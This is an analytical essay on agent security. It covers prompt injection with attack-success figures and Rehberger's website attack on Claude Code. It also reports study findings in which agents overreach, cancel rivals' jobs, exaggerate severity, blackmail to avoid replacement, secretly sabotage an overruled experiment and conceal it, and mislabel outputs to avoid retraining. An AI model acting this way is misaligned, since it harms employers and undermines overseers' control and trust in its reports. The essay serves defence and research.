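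### Neighbouring notions

Several other failures can end in the same unwanted deployment. They differ in who wanted the harm and who held the authority to do it:

| Notion | Who wanted the harm | Who held the authority | In the bug-ticket example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The writer of the text, or nobody | The agent, through the engineer's login | A ticket's text leads the agent to deploy |
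| Stolen credential | The thief | The thief, after the theft | An outsider copies the engineer's token and deploys with it |
| Trojan horse | Whoever built or altered the program | The program, because the engineer runs it | A tampered tool for reading tickets also deploys code |
| Malicious insider | The engineer | The engineer | The engineer has the agent deploy sabotaged code |
| Deceived insider | An outsider | The engineer | The engineer believes a false ticket and deploys |
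| Overreach | Nobody | The agent, through the engineer's login | The agent deploys although no text says to |
| Agent with aims of its own | No person | The agent, through the engineer's login | The agent deploys code that keeps it running after the task ends |

A confused deputy is a legitimate program that does harm because of someone else's input, whereas a Trojan horse is built to do harm while appearing useful. Siu and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that correctly places the order its user asked for, but through a tool an attacker has altered. The tool sends the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation, so the fault is in the tool rather than the agent.

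Whether an insider's misuse of an agent counts as a confused deputy attack depends on whose access the agent has. An insider who uses a shared agent to see a salary database they can't open themselves is the requester in such an attack. A malicious insider who stays within their own permissions is not, because the agent only saves them effort.

A deceived insider differs from a confused deputy because a person, rather than a program, makes the decision. This distinction is less clear when an agent asks for approval. If an outsider's ticket leads the agent to propose a deployment and the engineer approves it without reading it, the outsider has misled both the agent and the engineer.

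In the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy* (Karp, 2026), Douglas Crockford imagines a miscreant who asks a deputy for its private key and gets it. Karp replies that this isn't a confused deputy vulnerability, because a confused deputy uses its own permissions on a resource that someone else has designated. A ticket that leads the agent to deploy fits Karp's description. If a ticket instead gets the agent to reveal the engineer's token, the result is an ordinary stolen credential, which the thief can use without the agent.

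The last two rows of the table describe failures with no outside requester. In overreach, the agent goes too far in doing its job, while an agent with aims of its own pursues something nobody assigned. Siu and colleagues call the latter agentic misalignment and give the example of a cooking agent that copies itself to another server to avoid being shut down. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses words like "aims" to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like intent. A single deployment usually isn't enough to tell which of the two failures occurred.

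### The case against a broad term

Many writers on AI agents use "confused deputy" loosely. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) uses the term to mean that attacker-controlled input induces a privileged component to misuse its authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Neither description includes the core of the formal definitions, a comparison of the requester's privileges with the deputy's.

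The practical objection to this is that the failures need different remedies, and one name can hide that. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells agent security software, keep their other threats separate for this reason. Tying a token to its holder stops a thief from using it but doesn't help with the bug ticket, because the engineer's token never leaves the agent. Checking the logged-in user's permissions protects patients' records but not the engineer's company. A filter that removed every planted instruction from incoming text wouldn't prevent overreach, because overreach doesn't involve planted instructions.

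But Mellafe Zuvic makes a good case that a check on each tool call can work whatever caused the call. For one test, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a call that would redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, to stand in for the output of a compromised model. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, carried out the call under its default settings. Mellafe Zuvic's checking program refused it because the account wasn't on a list that the business had approved in advance. The program would refuse the same call from a real model, whether planted text or a hidden backdoor had caused it.

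This works because the check treats the model as an untrusted requester. The surrounding software, or harness, holds the authority, and the model only proposes calls. On this view the harness is the deputy, and it applies the same check whether a call results from an outsider's ticket or the agent's own overreach. William Leslie describes a similar structure in the thread with Karp. He writes that even in a capability system, a programmer can build a confused deputy by storing its capabilities in a table and letting the client pick one. An agent's list of tools is such a table if the text the agent reads can determine which tool it uses.

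But the check needs a rule that can be written beforehand. A business can list the accounts it pays into. The engineer's agent, however, may have good reason to deploy to the same server tomorrow, so a fixed list of permitted servers would also allow today's deployment. To refuse today's deployment, the rule would have to specify that today's assignment was a summary. A single control can therefore limit several kinds of failure when the permitted values are stable, but it is much weaker when they depend on the task.

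The narrower use of the term seems better for personal agents, even if the same control sometimes covers related problems. It focuses on whose words caused the action, which someone investigating the deployment would need to find out. If the colleague wrote the line, the company may need to talk to the colleague. If an outsider did, it should look for similar tickets. If nobody did, it should look at the agent and how much access it had. The engineer's name appears in the server's log in all three cases, so the investigator would have to work out which part of what the agent had read led it to deploy. Siu and colleagues describe doing this reliably as an open problem.

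## Why a language model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is following

The investigator's difficulty begins with the model's input, which combined the engineer's request and the stranger's ticket in one long text. The model based its next action on all of that text. Anyone who can write a ticket, an email or a web page that the agent will read can therefore influence the agent without access to it, and prompt injection relies on this.

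### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Before each step, the harness combines everything the model should consider into a single sequence. The developer's rules usually come first, perhaps including one against emailing customers without approval. The employee's request follows, then the agent's earlier tool calls and their results, which may include the full text of a stranger's email. The model writes both text and tool calls by repeatedly predicting a likely next token and adding it to the sequence.

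The harness uses special tokens to mark where the developer's rules end and the user's turn begins, and developers train models to give these parts different weight. But these tokens influence the model as other tokens do, by making some continuations more likely than others. An operating system can refuse to open a file however a program phrases the request, but nothing inside the model makes a comparable check that an instruction came from someone entitled to give it.

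Even when a label correctly identifies who sent some text, someone else may have written it. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into a request, the model receives the supplier's words labelled as the user's. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text in user messages among the issues that need specific prompts or harness designs.

### The comparison with databases

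Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. Many programs built each database request by joining their own command, in a language called SQL, to whatever a user had typed, which made SQL injection possible. Parameters prevent it by keeping the two apart:

```
Joined:         SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = '[typed text]'

Parameterised:  SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?
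                (the program sends the typed text separately)
```

In the parameterised version, the command is fixed and the typed text can only fill the gap in it. The database compares that text with supplier names. If the text is a working SQL command, it won't match any supplier.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. A language model makes no distinction between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token. Training, marking and detection are attempts to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that a classical confused deputy can be repaired, while a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" whose developers can only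 make attacks rarer and less harmful. David C also advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call.

The starting point correctly describes how models are built, but it doesn't help much in predicting how often they fail. A model can learn to treat a stranger's email differently from its user's request, and trained models do so most of the time. But this is a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it.

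It is harder to show that the flaw is permanent. David C says only that it "may never be totally mitigated", and the lack of a built-in boundary doesn't prove that no future design could have one. I think the nature of the agent's job supports the NCSC's pessimism better than the missing boundary does.

An agent that sorts tickets has to let their contents affect what it does, whereas a database never has to act on a supplier's name. False or misleading data could therefore still influence the agent's actions, even if it separated instructions from data perfectly.

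Repairs for the classical flaw are also limited. Capabilities would have stopped the attack on Hardy's billing file, but Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities leave other confused deputy attacks open. A database with parameterised queries will still store a false bank account number. But the parameters do stop typed text from becoming a command, a failure for which language models have no complete remedy.

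A remedy also has to be applied to the programs that need it. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that SQL injection led to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government in the 2010s because many organisations hadn't protected their websites. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

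### Training, marking and detection

Developers have three main defenses. They can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's rules outrank the user's request and both outrank anything in a document. They can mark untrusted text, for example by putting it between delimiters. They can also run a detector, usually a second, smaller model, that looks for attacks in what the agent reads.

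All three reduce the number of successful attacks. David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking data makes injection harder, and Surapani and colleagues count trained ranking as a useful first filter. They object to relying on it alone, because the component that might be fooled would then also enforce the rule.

The strongest evidence against these defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, the original tests had found attack success rates near zero, but those tests mostly used fixed collections of known attacks or general attack programs not adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries some text, measures how close it came to working, revises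 it and tries again.

Two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model. The results for most of the others were as follows:

| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injected instructions | 96% |
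| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded at rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The difference comes from the attacker being free to adapt. Many of the successful texts looked harmless. One described deleting a file as routine company policy, and another described the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. A detector strict enough to catch such texts would also block a lot of ordinary business email.

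These attackers had plenty of computing power, and the attacks on detectors could use the detector's confidence score as feedback. A real attacker may lack these advantages. But the researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, who had limited information about the systems. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios. The participants collectively succeeded in all of them, though this doesn't mean that any one participant could.

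Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem. They still recommend detectors as one layer of a defence, because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Success rates in 2026

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Published tests have also improved, and some now use adaptive attackers and state the number of attempts. The figures below are all for Anthropic's models, so they don't show how other companies' agents would perform. Most come from system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities and safety. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reported those for Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The last two rows come from *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026).

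| Agent | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no safeguards | up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, with safeguards | up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5, coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
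| Claude Code in Auto Mode, commissioned test | 72 scenarios, 10 runs each | 0.00% |
| Claude Code in Auto Mode, one researcher's targeted attack | small sample | about 60–80% |

How well a model resists attacks depends on the setting as well as the model. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in one coding test but often failed when it controlled a screen. Failure rates from different tests are hard to compare. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks less well in coding tests in June than the older Opus 4.6 had in February, and stronger attacks seem a more likely explanation than a weaker model.

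Later system cards report further improvement, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model at that date on an external prompt injection benchmark, but also reports that it accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

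The most optimistic claim comes from Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. He wrote that for Opus 5 the success rate "drops to ~0" when developers combine the model's training with prompt-injection probes and Auto Mode, Claude Code's automatic review of the agent's actions. The commissioned test in the table, with no successes in 720 runs, seems to support his claim.

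Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then attacked Claude Code in the same mode. According to Heaton, Rehberger built a website and asked the agent to summarise a page. The site blocked the agent's normal way of fetching the page, and the agent's workaround led it to download a bundle of files. The agent declined to run an unknown program in the bundle and wrote its own short script. But it ran the script in the folder containing Rehberger's files, and the script loaded one of them in place of a standard component.

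Rehberger's sample was small, so the 60–80% is a rough figure. The attack's design is more informative. "An attack does not tell the model what to do," Rehberger wrote, and this one contained no harmful instruction that a detector could find or that a model could be trained to rank below the user's. The agent was carrying out the employee's request throughout, so better recognition of who was giving orders would not have stopped the attack.

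The 0.00% attack success rate in the commissioned test is also less precise than it looks. If the 720 runs were independent, the true rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. But the runs repeated 72 scenarios, and zero successes in 72 independent trials would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about 4%. Neither figure covers kinds of attack the testers didn't try.

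### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Surapani and colleagues point out that a failure rate of a few percent may be tolerable when the result is a poor summary, but not when it is an action that nobody can undo. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, the calculation is simple:

```
p = chance that one attempt succeeds
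n = number of attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| 0.41% | 4.0% | 56.0% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 86.6% | over 99.9% |

Someone who sends email automatically can easily make a thousand attempts. A company may also face a thousand attackers who each try once, and the formula gives the same result.

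Real attempts aren't independent, though. For Opus 4.6, with a 17.8% chance of success per attempt, the formula predicts an 86% chance of at least one success within ten attempts, and near certainty by the 200th. The measured figure at 200 was 78.6%, probably because almost every attempt failed in some scenarios, while in others one of the first few succeeded.

When the chance of success differs between scenarios but stays fixed within each one, the share of scenarios in which repeated attempts succeed lies between the average rate for one attempt and the formula's result. If Fable 5's 0.41% is a rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed in somewhere between 0.41% and 56% of scenarios. That range is too wide to be of much use to an employer, who would need the figure for repeated attempts as well as the average. The formula also leaves out that an attacker can learn from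 each failure, which can raise the chance of success on later attempts.

### When one agent hands work to another

So far, one model has had the stranger's text in front of it along with the employee's request. Many systems split a job between agents, and then the agent that acts may see neither. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case:

1. A user authorises a main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
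2. The agent reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The main agent passes this to a finance agent, without passing on the limit that the task was only to read.
5. The payment system receives a valid credential from the finance agent and makes the payment.
6. The payment system knows which program called it, but it can't tell that a stranger's email prompted the call.

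The damage happens at the fourth step. The user gave the main agent authority to read, but the finance agent has its own authority to pay. Nothing passed between them shows that this job came with less authority than the finance agent normally uses. Agents tend to hand over work as a short summary, such as "pay this supplier", which may well omit where the instruction came from.

Training models to rank instructions by source is also less effective after a handover. A finance agent trained this way should distrust a payment request in an email. Here the request comes from the main agent, which is supposed to assign the finance agent's work, so even a perfect ranking would put the request near the top.

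Malicious text can spread beyond a single handover between agents. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues on "prompt infection", in which an instruction copies itself from agent to agent like a computer worm. An agent may also save a stranger's text in its notes, and a later session may read that text as the agent's own record. Patlan and colleagues found that agents can be more vulnerable to instructions planted in memory than to direct ones.

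Few companies seem able to reconstruct such a chain afterwards. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Surapani and colleagues, who cite the survey in their review, caution that it may not be representative.

### The comparison with phishing

People fall for deceptive messages too. In a phishing attack, an employee receives an email that seems to come from a manager or a supplier, and pays a false invoice or opens a harmful file. The attacker has no access of their own, so they use the employee's. Whether the attacker deceives a person or an agent, the payment system receives a valid login. The texts that fooled agents in the tests by Nasr and colleagues cited company policies and missing prerequisites, as a phishing email might.

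Comparing agents with employees supports the defenders of AI agents up to a point. Companies let employees read email even though none expects training to prevent all successful phishing. An agent doesn't get tired, and its developer can test it hundreds of times on the same scenario before release, then improve every copy with one update. A recent model may be harder to fool with a single, ordinary attempt than many employees are.

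However, an attacker can get access to a widely sold model, try thousands of messages on it in private and send only the one that works. Nobody can do this with a particular accountant, who would become suspicious after the first few odd emails and might warn colleagues. David C suggests that companies watch for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks. That is good advice for detecting attempts on the company's own system, but it won't detect tests that attackers run elsewhere.

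The same model also works for many employees at once. A message that fools one accountant may fail with the next, because people differ in what they notice, but agents that share a model and similar settings are more likely to fail together. A text that works on one agent may therefore work across a whole department or at other companies. Agents also read more of what outsiders send than employees do, including text that a person wouldn't see. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the recruiter's software reads it.

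An employee who doubts a message can check it another way, such as by phoning the manager who supposedly sent it. An agent may have no source except the text it is given. An employer can require a person to approve payments, as many already do for their staff, but the request for approval has to reach that person outside the conversation the attacker has influenced. If the agent writes the explanation that the person reads before approving, the attacker may have influenced that too.

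## Agents that go beyond the task with no attacker present

An agent can misuse an employee's access even when nobody has tried to mislead it, as when the engineer's agent summarised a bug ticket and then deployed its own fix. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, defines this kind of failure with two sets. D now stands for what someone has delegated, not for the deputy:

```
P = the actions the system permits
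D = the actions the assignment covers (all of them also in P)

overreach = an action that changes something
            and is in P but not in D
```

For the engineer's agent, P includes changing code and deploying it, while D includes only reading one ticket and writing a summary. The definition excludes actions that change nothing, so an agent that read the engineer's private mail while preparing its summary would not meet the definition, though most employers would object to what it did.

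### Why organisations leave the gap open

Companies grant permissions by role and seldom change them, but assignments can change every hour. Kanchi gives the example of an account on a build system, which tests code and turns it into releases. The account can cancel any job in the project, even when the ticket concerns only one release. No organisation rewrites its access rules for every ticket, and Kanchi argues that none could at scale.

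Custom and review mostly keep employees within their assigned work, even when their permissions allow more. An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has caused an incident, even if no system blocked the restart. This is usually called an unauthorised change. Companies have procedures for proposing, approving and reviewing changes because they expect permissions to be broader than assignments.

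These customs rely on background knowledge. The engineer usually knows which team owns the service and expects to hear from that team afterwards. An agent may start each session without this knowledge, and it can make dozens of changes before anyone reviews the first.

### How often agents exceed their authorisation

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents go beyond the task with no attacker present. The researchers collected 44 real cases from forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers, and rebuilt them as tasks with simulated software. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure on the agent to expand these into the 286 tasks of the AuthorizationBench benchmark.

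Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. The simulated software never blocks these actions, but an agent can always complete the task without them. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. In one run of this task, the agent posted the user's sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task but exceeded its authorisation.

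Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They ran each model in three harnesses at both low and high reasoning settings, which made 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged the runs and agreed with a human annotator about overreach in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the different combinations. The rate was almost the same among runs that completed the task (19.1%). More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one). In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action did direct harm, such as losing money or data, the rates were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

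Another 87 pairs compared malicious injections with ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction, an outdated instruction, or an approved procedure that takes more steps than an unauthorised shortcut.

| Model | Overreach under malicious injection | Overreach under ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
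| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All four | 17.6% | 23.5% |

The difference was statistically significant for every model except GLM 5.3. One likely reason is that developers train models to distrust planted commands, while a vague request from the user doesn't look suspicious. This doesn't show that vague requests are more dangerous than attackers, because the injections in the benchmark were fixed texts, and Nasr and colleagues found that attackers do far better when they can adapt.

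In some tasks, the ordinary pressure also comes from another person, who lacks authority but presents the unauthorised action as reasonable or urgent, like the colleague whose ticket asked for a deployment. In the narrower sense of the term, an agent that gives in is a confused deputy. The overall figure of 19.2% is even more mixed, because 118 of the 286 tasks contain malicious text.

### Asking first

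The agents could ask the user a question at any time, and in 31.8% of runs they did so before finishing the task. They exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of these runs and 21.6% of the others. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning setting and subject area, the odds of overreach were still about 40% lower in runs where the agent had asked.

Asking the user may well prevent overreach, since the simulated user refused any unauthorised action that an agent proposed. But the agents chose when to ask, and a task with an obvious boundary could lead an agent both to ask and to hold back, without the asking causing the restraint. Adjusting for ten broad subject areas doesn't remove this problem, because tasks within an area differ. The results could also understate the benefit of asking, if agents mostly ask when the pressure to overstep is strongest. A better test would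 run the same tasks with the option to ask switched on or off at random.

The simulated user was also unusually reliable. It had a list of the unauthorised actions, answered every message and didn't become less careful after repeated requests. A busy manager might approve the tenth request of the morning without reading it. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real users are needed before anyone treats the lower rate as a benefit of asking the user.

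An agent that asked about everything would rarely overreach, but it would save its user little work. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured both overreach and excessive caution. Ten models read 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios. When most of the students chose to hold back, the models chose to act 20% to 59% of the time, depending on the model. When most of the students chose to act, the models held back 19% to 29% of the time.

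The students often disagreed with each other, so their labels are only a rough standard. They also didn't treat the literal request as the limit of the assignment. In each of 12 pairs of scenarios, the user asked for the proposed action in one version and for something narrower in the other. For example, the agent might propose moving a meeting when the user had only asked for a report on calendar conflicts. With the narrower request, each model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The share of student votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and in 8 of the 12 narrower scenarios most students still voted to act.

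This makes D harder to define than it appears from the formula. If other people share the students' view, an agent that does only what its user literally asked will sometimes annoy the user, and one that guesses what else the user wants will sometimes overreach. The right guess may also vary between managers.

When Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools, every model stopped to ask less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. The cause is unclear because the two tests differ in several ways. For instance, the second never mentions permission. Still, an employer who asks an agent what it would do may overestimate how cautious it is.

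Much of the difficulty seems to come from unclear instructions. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit written policy on when to ask, they scored between 97% and 100%. But those cases were artificial, and the test left out the hard part, which is writing the policy. Organisations rely on custom largely to avoid writing such a policy for each assignment.

### Agents in competition

Kanchi's experiments gave agents an explicit assignment and a reason to ignore it. In the main experiment, two agents running the same model shared machines, and each had to finish a software release before a deadline. One agent started behind. A written record showed which release belonged to each agent, but each agent's permissions also let it cancel the other's jobs.

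In some runs, an agent's reward depended only on its own result. In others, it depended on doing better than the other agent:

```
reward = (1 − λ) × own score
         + λ × (50 + (own score − rival's score) / 2)

λ = 0: only the agent's own score counts
λ = 1: only the difference between the scores counts
```

With λ = 1, an agent that scores 0 while its rival scores 100 gets a reward of 0. If it cancels the rival's jobs so that both score 0, its reward rises to 50.

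Kanchi varied two other factors independently of the reward. The agent's list of possible actions either included acting on the rival's release or left it out, and the prompt either stated the consequence of doing so or didn't. The permissions and tools stayed the same throughout, so an agent could cancel the rival's jobs even when this wasn't on the list. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered with the rival's release:

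| Reward | Action listed | Consequence stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | no | yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | yes | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | yes | yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | yes | no | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | yes | yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent in this experiment interfered unless the action was on its list, but two results from GLM-5 weaken that finding. It often returned no text in two of the conditions without a listed action, and in an earlier, smaller test it interfered once in ten runs without a listed action. Kanchi doesn't claim that listing is always necessary. Listing clearly had a large effect here, though, and harness developers decide what goes on the list. A developer who adds options for convenience could change how agents behave without changing any permissions.

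In a second setting, where the agents handled security incidents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in 9 of 10 runs when the list included the action and its effect. The newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across the two settings. But each model had only 10 or 20 runs in each condition, and Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test.

About 88% of the newer models' refusals mentioned harm or fairness, while only about 28% mentioned whose work it was. A model that holds back because an action would hurt someone may still go ahead when the action looks harmless. Zhang and colleagues open their paper with an invented case of this sort, in which a user asks for suggestions on which emails to delete and the agent deletes some unimportant ones itself.

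Kanchi then added a check that refused any action on the other agent's incident. Without the check, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 24, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15 and 14 runs, respectively. The check prevented all interference and missed deadlines. A second version, in which a model reviewed each action, also prevented all interference, but one deadline was still missed. In that run, an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident, which moved it ahead of the other agent's in the queue.

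The agent's assignment included setting the severity of its own incident, so neither check gave grounds to refuse the exaggerated rating. The exaggeration counts as overreach only if D describes the action as "set the severity correctly" rather than just "set the severity". A program can enforce the stricter wording only if it can determine the correct severity.

### What simulated tasks leave out

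In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authorisation 19.2% of the time. The researchers started from cases in which agents had gone wrong and built some pressure to overstep into every task. They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them, but their data don't support this prediction for everyday work, because nobody knows how often an employee's requests contain such pressures.

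The simulated software also can't reproduce the informal permissions in a real office, where everyone may know that the finance team doesn't mind if someone corrects a typo in its spreadsheet. Runs ended after about five minutes or 35 turns, too soon to show whether an agent would drift from its assignment over several days. The benchmark misses any unauthorised action that isn't on the task's list.

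User reports avoid some of these problems but have others. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a model to find 6,623 complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. Of these complaints, 7.5% were about agents acting outside the task, 4.2% were about agents taking consequential actions without asking, and only 1.2% were about agents asking too often.

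These are shares of complaints, not of tasks. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and they can't post about an unauthorised change they never noticed. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how common a failure was on Reddit and how many of those users had encountered it. The share for excessive questions may be low partly because people don't mind them much, since survey participants rated them among the least serious failures.

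Survey participants also expected the most serious failures, such as getting around security controls and taking major steps without asking, to be the hardest to notice. Each participant rated only five of the 23 types of failure, and some ratings were guesses about failures they had never experienced. But the pattern is a problem for any employer that relies on staff to catch overreach, including companies that grant broad permissions and count on custom and review to limit how they are used. One participant had stopped trusting the agent's summary of its changes and now read the changes directly.

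### Agents with aims of their own

In most of these cases, the agent went too far while doing what its user wanted. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether agents would deliberately act against the company they worked for. The models it tested are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In the best-known scenario, an agent manages email for a fictional company and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to replace it that day. Anthropic tested 16 models and arranged the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to avoid replacement. In the main version, the agent's goal also conflicted with the company's new direction, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of runs. No model chose blackmail when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflicting goal.

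The agent had permission to send email, but no one had asked it to threaten anybody. Anthropic acknowledges that the scenario was contrived. Real employees and agents nearly always have more options than blackmail and failure. Anthropic also knew of no such case outside its tests.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause of this behaviour in Anthropic's own models. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with almost no examples of an agent using tools. In the unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from general text, including stories about AI systems that turn on people. Training on conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas greatly reduced the behaviour. Training on scenarios much like the test also brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail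 rate close to zero, but that model still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

A good score on a known test is therefore weak evidence about other situations. *From 8B to Frontier*, a rerun of the 2025 scenarios on 22 models, found blackmail rates of 0% to 1% for recent Claude and GPT models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro still chose blackmail in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 94%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0%, identified the scenario as a test, so its score may be a poor guide to how it would act at work.

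In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at a fictional AI project and objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead considered the objection and overruled it. The agent then secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so that the run appeared to succeed but had no effect, and left this out of its report. It admitted the change only when the lead asked about it directly.

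Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Eleven other models hid their interference in only 1 of 220 runs, but most sometimes interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce such failures and refined them on particular models, so these numbers don't rank the models or predict how often this happens in practice.

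Another test had models judge the output of other models, a job many companies already give them. The judge had to label whether a model that had refused on ethical grounds had followed its operator's instructions. When told that the correct label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt reversed that consequence, the error rate was 3.3%. Stricter labelling instructions largely fixed this for Opus 4.8. Like the exaggerated severity in Kanchi's experiment, the wrong label was a false report within the agent's assignment, so a permissions check would not have caught it.

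### Confused or disloyal

Hardy's compiler would not have overwritten the billing file if it could have specified whose authority it was using. It may similarly help to ask whether a clearer assignment would have changed what an agent did.

Clearer instructions would probably have prevented much ordinary overreach, judging by how well models follow explicit rules, but they helped only in part with the blackmail in 2025. When Anthropic added direct instructions against such behaviour, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking secrets in a related scenario fell from 96% to 75%. In the sabotage case, the agent had already read the project lead's final decision, so there was nothing left to clarify. "Disloyal" describes that agent better than "confused". Anthropic similarly compared its misbehaving agents to a trusted employee who turns against the company,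 and wrote that their actions came "not from confusion or error".

Kanchi's older models are harder to classify. In 88% of the cases where they interfered with a rival's release, they mentioned the reward or their standing against the rival in their written reasoning. The people who set up the task supplied both the reward and the record of who owned which release. The agents pursued the reward at the expense of the ownership record, which looks more like the result of a badly designed incentive than disloyalty.

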